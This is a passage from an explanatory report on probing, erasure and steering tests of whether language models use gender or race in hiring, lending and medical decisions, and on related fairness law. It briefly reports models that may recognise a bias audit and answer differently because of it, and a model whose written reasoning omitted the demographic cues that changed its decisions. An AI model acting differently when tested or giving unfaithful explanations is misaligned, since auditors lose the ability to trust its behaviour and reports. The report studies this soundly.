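A probe could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing them did not harm the model's output. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and behavioural effect had a magnitude of only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a property a probe can read may be irrelevant to the model's output, at least at that layer.

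The effect also depended on the layer at which the team removed the property. When the words were visible, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where word-prediction accuracy fell by 41 points. When the team hid each word and BERT had to infer it from context, the damage peaked around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could detect parts of speech accurately only in the last layers. With visible words, removing any of the four properties tested layer by layer (coarse parts of speech, named entities, phrase starts and phrase ends) improved word prediction at certain layers. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the model.

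### Two controls

Deleting hundreds of directions from a vector of 768 numbers will damage almost any model. The first control therefore removes the same number of directions at random. If random removal does as much harm as the targeted removal, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property. In the test of grammatical relations, random removal left only 12.3% accuracy, so most of the damage from the targeted removal is not evidence that the model uses those relations.

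In the other control, the team restored the information by attaching 32 numbers encoding the correct label to each edited vector, then retrained the final layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information as well. Recovery above 94% is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the labels to unedited vectors and retraining also raised accuracy by three to four points. The retrained layer may also use the labels differently from how the original layer used the information.

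### The 2025 re-examination

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the three properties that had mattered most. INLP needed 779, 765 and 240 projections to remove them, whereas mean projection and LEACE needed one per label (41, 45 and 12). The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal.

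| What was removed | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, with INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Property, with mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Property, with LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

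For two of the three properties, grammatical relations and fine-grained parts of speech, random removal hurt BERT more than INLP did. By the method's own rule, INLP therefore gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. The original paper found a large effect for fine-grained parts of speech, but it did not reappear. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in INLP's training, which led it to remove more directions this time. The same two properties also failed the control when BERT had to predict hidden words.

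Mean projection and LEACE lowered accuracy more than random removal in every case, and giving the labels back restored it to almost 97%. This is better evidence for the original conclusion that BERT uses grammar, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points in the original experiment and by 7 to 15 with the newer methods. Fine-grained parts of speech now matter more than grammatical relations, the reverse of the original order.

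Even the newer figures depend on the erasure method. Probes recovered grammatical relations equally poorly after mean projection and after LEACE, but BERT's score fell by twice as many points after mean projection, probably because it moves the vectors further from those the frozen final layer was trained on. Both methods remove only linear information, so the figures may understate how much BERT uses these relations.

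The re-examination left out named entities and phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. The original null results came from phrase boundaries, so the finding closest to what certification would require has not been re-examined. The published figures also come from single runs.

### Erasing the answer without changing the answers

If erasing gender from a model changes nothing, a firm still cannot conclude that the model does not use gender. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) shows that this inference can fail badly. It studies models that read two sentences differing in one phrase and decide whether the second follows from the first. "She owns a dog" follows from "She owns a poodle", but negating both sentences reverses the inference. By design, the correct answer depends on only two features: which phrase is more general, and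 whether the context reverses the inference.

One model was right 79.8% of the time. Erasing either feature with INLP changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and erasing both together raised it by 0.3. Erasing the correct answer itself lowered a linear probe's accuracy at reading the answer from 78% to 41%, but lowered the model's own accuracy only to 78.2%.

A model cannot keep answering correctly if its representations contain no information about the answers, so the erasure must have been incomplete. Rozanova and colleagues describe the model's final classifier as linear. If it was, it was itself a linear probe that predicted the answer far better than INLP's probes did. But the standard classifier for RoBERTa models like this one includes a nonlinear step, which may have used information that linear probes could not extract.

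INLP may remove too little when a property has few labels and the representation is large and redundant. This would be a particular problem for gender, which most studies treat as binary. The random control does not help here, because removing a few random directions almost never has an effect. An alternative is to keep only the directions that the probes found and delete everything else. As more directions were kept, accuracy rose much faster with directions for the answer than with random ones. But keeping just three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy, so a tester would have to compare against many random draws.

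In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how complete a removal is. They train a separate probe on unedited vectors and check how close its predictions come to even odds after the edit. If the probe still assigns 80% probability to the true value of a two-valued property, the removal is 40% complete. They also measure how little the edit affects another property, and combine the two scores into a reliability score. In tests of whether BERT matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects, removal methods were far less reliable than edits that switched the property to its opposite value. More reliable edits also changed BERT's behaviour more. A small behavioural effect may therefore mean only that the edit was weak.

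### A second copy

A model may store an attribute twice and use the copy that the tester did not edit. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a vector that contains the same information in both halves. If a probe learns to use only the second half and the model uses only the first, an edit guided by the probe will not change the model's output.

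They found this kind of redundancy in BERT. The first half of each vector carried an estimated 2.2 units of information about a word's place in the sentence structure and the second half 2.6, but the whole vector carried only 2.7. They then trained probes with random parts of the input hidden, which forced the probes to learn every copy. Using these probes to guide edits, they found that some fine-tuned models used sentence structure, although earlier tests had found no evidence of this.

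INLP and LEACE are less vulnerable to a second copy of the attribute within one vector, because INLP keeps training new probes and LEACE removes all covariance with the attribute. Neither can remove a copy stored at a token that the tester did not edit, such as the name of a women's college elsewhere in the CV.

### Decisions that flip in both directions

Suppose the removal is complete and the firm compares interview rates before and after it. The firm has 1,000 applicants, half for engineering jobs and half for care work. Before the removal, its model favours men for engineering and women for care work, and afterwards it treats men and women alike.

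| Applicants | Invited before erasure | Invited after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 250 women, engineering | 50 | 75 |
| 250 men, engineering | 100 | 75 |
| 250 women, care work | 100 | 75 |
| 250 men, care work | 50 | 75 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

The overall interview rate is 30% both times, and the model invites 150 women and 150 men before and after, so neither figure shows that at least 100 decisions have changed. At least 50 people have gained an interview and at least 50 have lost one. The firm would see this only by comparing each applicant's two decisions, or by breaking the rates down by gender and job together.

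Similar patterns occur in real models. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) had the language model Gemma-2-9B assign racial labels to professions and measured how far the labels departed from an even split. Switching off internal features linked to race reduced this bias for engineers, developers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove sex, race and age from representations of chest X-rays, then retrained the disease classifiers. With BiomedCLIP, the average AUC fell by only about 0.02, but error rates changed more for some age groups. Before the removal, the classifiers wrongly called patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than patients aged 60 to 80. Afterwards, the gap was 5.4 points. Patients aged 80 and over went from being wrongly called healthy 2.7 points less often than the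 60-to-80 group to 3.5 points more often. A hospital that looked only at the average AUC would have missed these changes, although the figures come from only three training runs.

Reading a model's explanations is no substitute for comparing its decisions on inputs that differ only in the attribute. Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the signals of race or gender. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

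### A task that does not call on the attribute

A model may not use an attribute in the test but still use it elsewhere. When BERT's input included the words it had to predict, removing phrase boundaries slightly improved its predictions. When those words were hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The effects are small, but they suggest that phrase boundaries became useful when the task was harder.

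Changing a hiring prompt can change whether a model shows racial bias. When the prompt described the employer, three commercial models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Someone who ran an amnesic test only in the setting without a gap could have found no effect of race and wrongly concluded that the model never uses it.

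They also ran what amounts to an amnesic test on four open models by neutralising race and gender directions at every layer and token. In the realistic settings, this reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points. Directions learned from names also reduced the bias that arose when CVs mentioned historically Black colleges, which is good evidence that the models had been using a general representation of race. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, but individual decisions could have flipped in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

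A model's internal signals may also differ between demographic groups even when its hiring rates are equal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, but internal signals that influenced hiring did. With a different job or a stricter threshold, that difference might lead to different decisions.

### Not needed or not used?

The largest health study addresses a slightly different question. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They removed the linear signal for each of 24 patient characteristics from six models' representations, then retrained a linear classifier to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

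| Characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | Average loss of AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to decode than sex or race, but removing it caused much larger losses. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses, while the choice of model explained almost none.

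Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing the linear signal for sex, so a small loss shows that the classifier did not need that signal. The original classifier might still have used it, with other features taking over after the removal. To test whether it did, they would have had to keep the original classifier frozen. The removal was also incomplete, since a neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. A nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking of the five characteristics they tested, so sex and race probably matter less than heart failure, but this does not show that the classifiers don't use sex or race at all.

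### What a null result supports

Suppose the firm has dealt with each of these problems. It erased gender at every layer and token, and new probes of several kinds could not predict gender from any of the edited vectors. It used real CVs and the prompts it uses in practice, and compared the decision on every applicant with and without the erasure. It also trained a copy of the model to favour men slightly and confirmed that the same test detected the bias.

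If none of 1,000 decisions changed, the firm could say with 95% confidence that the erasure would change at most 0.3% of decisions on similar CVs. For a subgroup of 50 applicants, the limit would be about 6%. If some decisions did change, the firm would have to compare that number with the number changed by an equally large random edit. It should also decide beforehand how much change counts as negligible. Askari and Golnari use an equivalence test for this, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a preset range. A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the sample was too small.

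The firm can also check the null result against its own interview rates. A complete erasure makes the model invite women and men at the same rate, so it can leave every decision unchanged only if the two rates were already equal. If the model invites 30% of men and 25% of women both before and after the erasure, the erasure was incomplete.

If the rates differ because men and women have different occupations, completely erasing gender will also remove information about occupation, so some decisions will change even if the model does not use gender itself. To separate the effects of gender and occupation, the firm would need another test, such as activation patching, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts with amnesic probing. The firm would copy the part of the representation that encodes gender from one CV into another with the same occupation, and see whether that is enough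 to change the decision.

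## Do fair decisions and attribute-free representations go together?

Fair decisions and attribute-free representations often do not go together. If a representation carries no information about an attribute, any classifier that uses only that representation approves each group at the same rate. But a model can approve two groups equally often and still encode which group each person belongs to. Equal approval rates are also only one kind of fairness. A classifier can reject many more suitable women than suitable men even if its representation carries no information about gender.

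### Equal approval rates with race still encoded

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a draft paper by two Bank of England researchers, studied mortgage decisions made by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 48 layers. The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model had to approve or deny each application.

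The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its answers differed within only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black-associated names to about 0.75 in favour of white-associated names. The model's confidence in its answers did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

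Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the groups' average vectors at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The distance between the averages grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the penultimate layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Much of the later growth may only reflect longer vectors, since the distance was about 1% of the length of a single vector at both layer 24 and layer 46. But any real difference in averages lets some linear probe beat a constant guess, by the LEACE theorem.

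To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they used steering, which means adding a direction associated with an attribute to a model's activations. If μ is the average for Black-associated names minus the average for white-associated names at some layer, the edited vector is

h + αμ or h − αμ

with α between 5 and 40. They tested 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. Adding 40μ in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Subtracting μ from the approved applications with Black-associated names had little effect, and so did steering denied applications in either direction.

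In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering disrupted the output too much to produce reliable reversals.

### What a forty-fold push can show

The natural difference between the groups corresponds to α = 1. At α = 40, the added vector is about 40% as large as the representation, far larger than the shift from changing a name. The reversals therefore show that race-related information can influence the decision, but not that it does so when the model runs normally.

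A rough calculation shows that the two results barely conflict. Suppose the effect of steering is proportional to α, and the values of α at which the model would deny each approved applicant are spread evenly from 0 to 40. The natural difference would then reverse one approval in forty. The model approved 409 applicants with white-associated names, so this would mean about ten extra denials among their Black-named counterparts, or 0.7 percentage points, which is just inside the interval from the 1,500 pairs. The effect of steering may not be proportional to α, so the experiment cannot establish that an effect of this size exists, but the audit of decisions cannot rule it out.

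Tripathy and Buckmann support their reading with two further tests. In a placebo test, they built the pairs from two names associated with the same race. The difference vector was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer approvals, so the main result does not come merely from changing a name. However, multiplying a shorter vector by the same α also gives a weaker push, so a fairer placebo would scale the vector to the same length as the original. The reverse push does control for length. It was as long as the original push but left most approvals of Black-named applicants intact, so the model does not simply deny applicants whenever someone disturbs its activations.

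The other test concerned the late layers, where the difference was largest but steering had little effect. The researchers added the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24, and the vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at α = 10. They conclude that the late layers still carry information that could affect the decision, and that the model has learned not to use it there. The result is reasonable evidence that the late difference is more than noise, but weaker evidence that the signal has become more potent, because the late vectors are longer and the procedure does not rescale them.

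An experiment with prompts gives a better idea of the practical risk because it doesn't edit the activations directly. A second language model searched for underwriting instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names while changing approvals for white-associated names as little as possible. The table shows the approval rates on 500 new pairs for the best instructions from each of four searches.

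| Instructions | White-associated names | Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Judge "social credibility", including the name | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Judge whether name and location fit together | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Judge "professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Scrutinise unfamiliar profiles | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the instructions mentions race, but the two that produced the largest gaps tell the model to consider names, which a bank would probably notice. Still, the model that passed the original audit discriminated heavily when the prompt changed, so the audit's result holds only for the prompt it used.

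Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are each active only occasionally. They found no feature that corresponded to race. An auditor who relied on this tool alone could have declared race absent from the model, even though steering the model along a race direction changed its decisions.

### Steering as an audit

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, avoid very large pushes by calibrating the steering. Their audit of gender works as follows:

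1. Run the model on texts that vary in how masculine or feminine they are, and compute a gender direction v from the activations. Texts on which the model's own output leans more strongly towards one gender get more weight.
2. Scale v so that −1 and +1 mark the ends of the range that a separate set of texts produces.
3. For each test case, remove the existing component along v, measured from a neutral reference point, then add λv for eleven values of λ from −1 to 1.
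4. Fit a straight line to the model's outputs against λ. Its slope is the sensitivity score.

An ordinary audit changes the input instead, for example by replacing "male" with "female" on a loan application. The two methods can disagree because the audit's result also depends on how far the edit moves the representation along v. If the output depends roughly linearly on the representation, the gap the audit finds is the slope multiplied by that distance. Suppose the slope is 5 points per unit. If changing one word moves the representation by 0.1, the gap is half a point. Changing many gendered details might move it by 1, which would produce a gap of 5 points.

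Cyberey and colleagues tested this on 1,000 German loan applicants by measuring the probability that a model rates an applicant as a bad credit risk. The table shows how many percentage points higher that probability is for women than for men. The last column comes from a check on the method, in which they left gender unstated and inserted first names that belong almost exclusively to one sex in US records.

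| Model | Stated gender | Steering slope | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender suggested almost no bias, but names produced a gap six times as large, in the direction steering had indicated. For the finance model Fin-Llama3, names and steering also showed the model favouring the same sex. This is good evidence that steering can reveal a dependence that ordinary inputs can trigger. The close match in size for Llama is partly due to scaling, because the slope covers a change of 1 in λ, while moving from the masculine end to the feminine end changes λ by 2. Steering vectors computed from a different set of texts gave slopes with the same signs, but the slope for Ministral was only −0.9.

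Steering could also have disturbed how the model handles credit history or savings. To check, the team estimated how much of the variation in predictions each financial variable accounted for. Steering changed these shares, which range from 0 to 1, by at most 0.01. Stating the gender changed them by at most 0.02, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The gender direction was therefore fairly well isolated from these variables, although the estimates assume that the variables are independent of each other, which is not quite true.

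The courtroom task produced less consistent results. The models read one remark by a defendant and decided whether to convict. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted 2.9 points more often when the remark was in African American English than when an equivalent remark was in mainstream English. Steering it towards "Black" gave a slope of 19.7 points with one vector but only 4.6 with another. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. The other three models also convicted less often when the prompt described the defendant as Black, but more often when steered towards "Black".

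Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models do not always associate a dialect with the group the labels assign to it. Alternatively, an open mention of race may trigger behavior the models learned in training against discrimination. Either way, a firm could not report a single figure for how much these models' decisions depend on race.

On the other two tasks, university admissions and medical questions, both methods found gaps below one point for most models, so the steering audit does not find bias everywhere. But a slope of zero would not show that an attribute is absent. The model in the earlier example stores a code for gender but decides by experience alone, so its slope for gender is zero. The method also assumes that a single direction represents the attribute, which is not true in the four-cluster example.

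### Fairness that depends on the test

Karvonen and Marks found that realistic prompts produced hiring gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, although every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The same instructions had kept the gaps close to zero in a simple test. Removing phrases about diversity from the employer's description did not eliminate the gaps.

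Some tests may also be too easy for models to recognise. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asked five models to rank candidates who differed only in demographic signals, and the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby. When asked about the hobby version, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They might therefore have declared ties because the qualifications were identical or because they recognised an audit, and this design cannot show which. Submitting one application at a time, as the mortgage and hiring studies did, makes the comparison less obvious.

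To neutralise race and gender in the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed two things for each attribute and layer: a unit direction u, based on the difference between the groups' average activations, and a value b halfway between the groups' average positions along u. For a single attribute, the edit is

h → h − (h·u − b)u

After the edit, every vector has the same position, b, along u. The directions came from short synthetic descriptions of people, but the edit also worked on real CVs, where it typically left gaps of under one point. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The choice of b matters, because setting it to zero stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

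The smaller gaps do not show that race or gender is absent after the edit. The edit does not even guarantee that the groups have equal averages. Before computing u, Karvonen and Marks divide each number in the difference vector by that number's standard deviation, so u usually points in a different direction from the difference vector. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then u points along (2, 1), and after the edit the averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8). A linear probe could use that difference. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to neutralise the attributes' influence on decisions, not necessarily to erase the concepts.

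### Unfair decisions without the attribute

Decisions based only on an attribute-free representation are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity, but many people would also want equal opportunity, which requires that suitable applicants have the same chance of an interview whatever their group. These decisions can fail that standard for at least three reasons.

The groups may have different shares of suitable applicants. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 30 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men are suitable, and that the firm invites the best 40 of every 100 in each group. It invites every suitable woman and 10 unsuitable ones, but rejects 10 of the 50 suitable men. The interview rates are equal, but a suitable man has a 20% chance of rejection while a suitable woman has none.

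Even with equal shares, the model may judge one group less accurately because it saw fewer examples of that group in training. Suppose the firm's encoder gives each applicant a code, high or low, and that half of the women and half of the men get each code. The code is independent of gender, so no probe can beat guessing. Half of each group is suitable, but the firm trained the encoder mainly on men's CVs:

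| | Suitable among high codes | Suitable among low codes | Suitable applicants rejected if the firm invites high codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Women | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The firm invites half of each group, but a suitable woman is three times as likely to miss out as a suitable man. The difference is in how the code relates to suitability, so the firm could not detect it by testing the representation alone and would also need to know who was suitable.

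The firm's records may be wrong about who is suitable. Suppose 50 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men are suitable, but past recruiters recognised all 50 of the men and only 30 of the women. The firm trains a model on these records and invites 50 people from each group. The 50 men it invites are exactly the suitable ones. It also invites the 30 women whom recruiters recognised, plus 20 of the remaining 70. Of those 70 women, 20 are suitable, so if the model cannot tell them apart from the rest, about 6 of the 20 places go to suitable women. The firm invites all the suitable men but only about 71% of the suitable women. An audit based on the same records would find no problem, because everyone recorded as suitable got an interview.

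*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that the developer of a representation cannot guarantee fairness in advance for every population, even when fairness means demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the developer needs true labels as well as a sample from the population on which the model will be used.

### Does less leakage mean fairer decisions?

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared methods for reducing bias on two tasks. The first was predicting the sentiment of tweets drawn from the same source as DIAL, with dialect as the protected attribute, and the second was predicting occupation in Bias in Bios, with gender as the protected attribute. In the tweet training set, 80% of the African-American English tweets were happy and 80% of the Standard American English tweets were sad, while the test set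 was balanced.

They trained a neural network probe on each classifier's final representations. For each label, they also measured the gap between the groups in how often the classifier assigned that label when it was correct. The table shows the probe's accuracy and the average gap in percentage points, with larger gaps weighted more heavily.

| Method | Tweets: probe accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: probe accuracy | Biographies: gap |
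|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Adjusted sampling of groups | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Attribute supplied to the classifier | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive training | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

Shen and colleagues' contrastive training mixes the groups' representations while keeping those with different task labels apart. It hid the attribute best on both tasks, but on the biographies its gap between groups was slightly larger than with ordinary training. The classifier that received the attribute directly had some of the smallest gaps. It could be fairer because balancing the groups' influence during training made the attribute less useful as a shortcut.

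Shen and colleagues report correlations between the two kinds of fairness of 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies. These figures deserve little weight because they come from only five groups of methods, and drawing 20,000 simulated results for each group adds no new evidence. The individual counterexamples are more convincing, but they concern reduced leakage, since no method made the attribute completely unreadable.

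Older research asked whether stereotyped associations inside a model predict biased behaviour. Having such associations is different from encoding an applicant's gender in a way a probe can read. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no reliable link for word embeddings and advised developers to test applications directly. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) examined 19 language models and found that measures of association and measures of biased behaviour did not necessarily agree. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argued that this is unsurprising because the two can be independent.

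Some of the disagreement came from mismatched tests. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a strong correlation on Bias in Bios when the internal measurement came from the same dataset as the task, but almost none (r² = 0.025) when it came from another dataset. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison using the same words for both measurements. It found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech.

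In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) gave three language models openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuations described a woman or a man. They also measured where the representations of the same openings lay along a gender direction. The occupations whose representations leaned most towards one gender tended to lean the same way in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the gender direction at every layer and token reduced a score for stereotyping across occupations from 0.44 to 0.08. The score treats neutral text as unbiased, so the removal may partly have worked by stopping the model from mentioning gender at all.

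The team then fine-tuned the models to reduce gender bias. On a scale from −1 (always male) to +1 (always female), Llama's score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17, but the internal associations weakened only slightly. Stereotypes returned when the team asked for a description in the style of the 1950s, but this is weak evidence of hidden bias because that style implies the gender roles of the time. A plain request for a bedtime story about a nurse or an electrician is a better test. Fine-tuning reduced stereotyping in short sentences but not at all in these stories.

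A model that represents an attribute less can even be more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3 before and after the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with positive or negative words, the 70-billion-parameter models paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time before that training and 91.4% after it. An unbiased model would do so half the time. But when the models were asked openly whether they agreed with such associations, agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%.

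Experiments on the smaller 8-billion-parameter models suggested why. After the training, the model was more likely to represent "black" and "white" as colours than as races. When Sun and colleagues replaced those representations with ones from a text explicitly about race, the rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They infer that a model has to recognise race before its training against racial bias can take effect. The pairings may partly reflect associations with the colour black, since adding an explicit reference to colour left the larger model's rate at 93.6%. Using names associated with Black and white people instead gave that model a rate of 38.5%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about decisions on real applicants, but it shows that making a model represent race more clearly can reduce a measured bias.

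## What could a certificate license, and how should it be worded?

A certificate based on failed probes could help a firm decide whether to release a new version of its model. It could not justify giving the model's vectors to outsiders or declaring a dataset free of sensitive information, because those uses require the attribute to be absent. In a discrimination case, evidence about the model's decisions would be more useful than the certificate. None of the European or American laws described below requires a developer to prove anything about a model's internal representations.

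### Releasing embeddings

Suppose the firm wants to share its vectors (embeddings) for past applicants with a software supplier. The supplier could train any classifier on them at any time, and the firm could not take them back, so the firm needs a claim that covers every classifier. In practice, the firm would replace each vector with a short code and prove an upper limit on how well anyone could tell the groups apart, as FARE does.

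A representation that contains no information at all about a protected attribute may still fail to protect applicants if the supplier has other information. In the earlier example of senior and junior applicants, one number was positive for senior women and junior men and negative for everyone else, so it did not reveal gender on its own. But a supplier that finds out from a networking site who is senior can use that number to work out everyone's gender.

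Small leaks also add up. A certified gap of five points limits balanced accuracy to 52.5% for one code, but someone with 100 such codes for the same person could guess the protected attribute correctly about 69% of the time if the codes' errors are independent.

European data protection law also takes account of who receives the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), this depends on what each holder can realistically do with the data. Sharing vectors with one supplier and publishing them online would therefore need separate assessments.

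Erasing gender would not make the vectors anonymous, because a vector could still identify an applicant by a unique combination of past jobs.

### Claiming that a dataset or model holds no sensitive data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list these as data about a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, and genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Gender and age are not on the list, so a certificate about gender would not show that a dataset is free of sensitive data in this sense.

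In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information can fall under Article 9 of the GDPR even if it reveals a person's sexual orientation only indirectly. By the same reasoning, a vector stored with an applicant's name could be sensitive if someone could infer the applicant's religion from it. It is less clear whether this applies when nobody has tried to make the inference.

Average leakage is the wrong measure for a firm that wants to say its dataset contains no sensitive personal data. In a 2023 case against Meta, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them at collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. As an earlier example showed, two points of leakage can mean that a probe identifies the attribute with certainty for about 4% of people. The firm therefore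 needs evidence that the attribute is absent for everyone in the dataset, or that nobody in it is identifiable.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a trained model counts as anonymous. For every person in the training data, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract that person's personal data from the model or that the model's answers would reveal it. The assessment must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

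This anonymity test concerns the people in the training data, whereas a gender probe usually concerns new applicants. A model could therefore be anonymous even if it infers every new applicant's gender. It could also reproduce someone's CV from its training data even if gender can't be read from the layer the firm tested. The opinion does not analyse Article 9, so finding a model anonymous would not settle how the firm may handle applicants' sensitive data.

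Some of the opinion's advice on evidence would suit a probe certificate. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. The developer's records should ideally cover who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If an authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer failed to meet its duty of accountability.

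These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on a package of data protection amendments. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that, in its negotiations with the European Parliament, the Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data.

### Defending a decision system

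American law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both in employment. European equality law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

To defend itself against a claim of disparate treatment, the firm would want to show that its system does not use gender. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described a test of causation that changes one thing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes. Comparing decisions on CVs that differ only in signs of gender roughly applies this test, and amnesic probing can add to the evidence. A probe's failure to find gender adds little, because an applicant could rebut it with one such pair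 of CVs that received different decisions.

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps, which Congress wrote into the law in 1991:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

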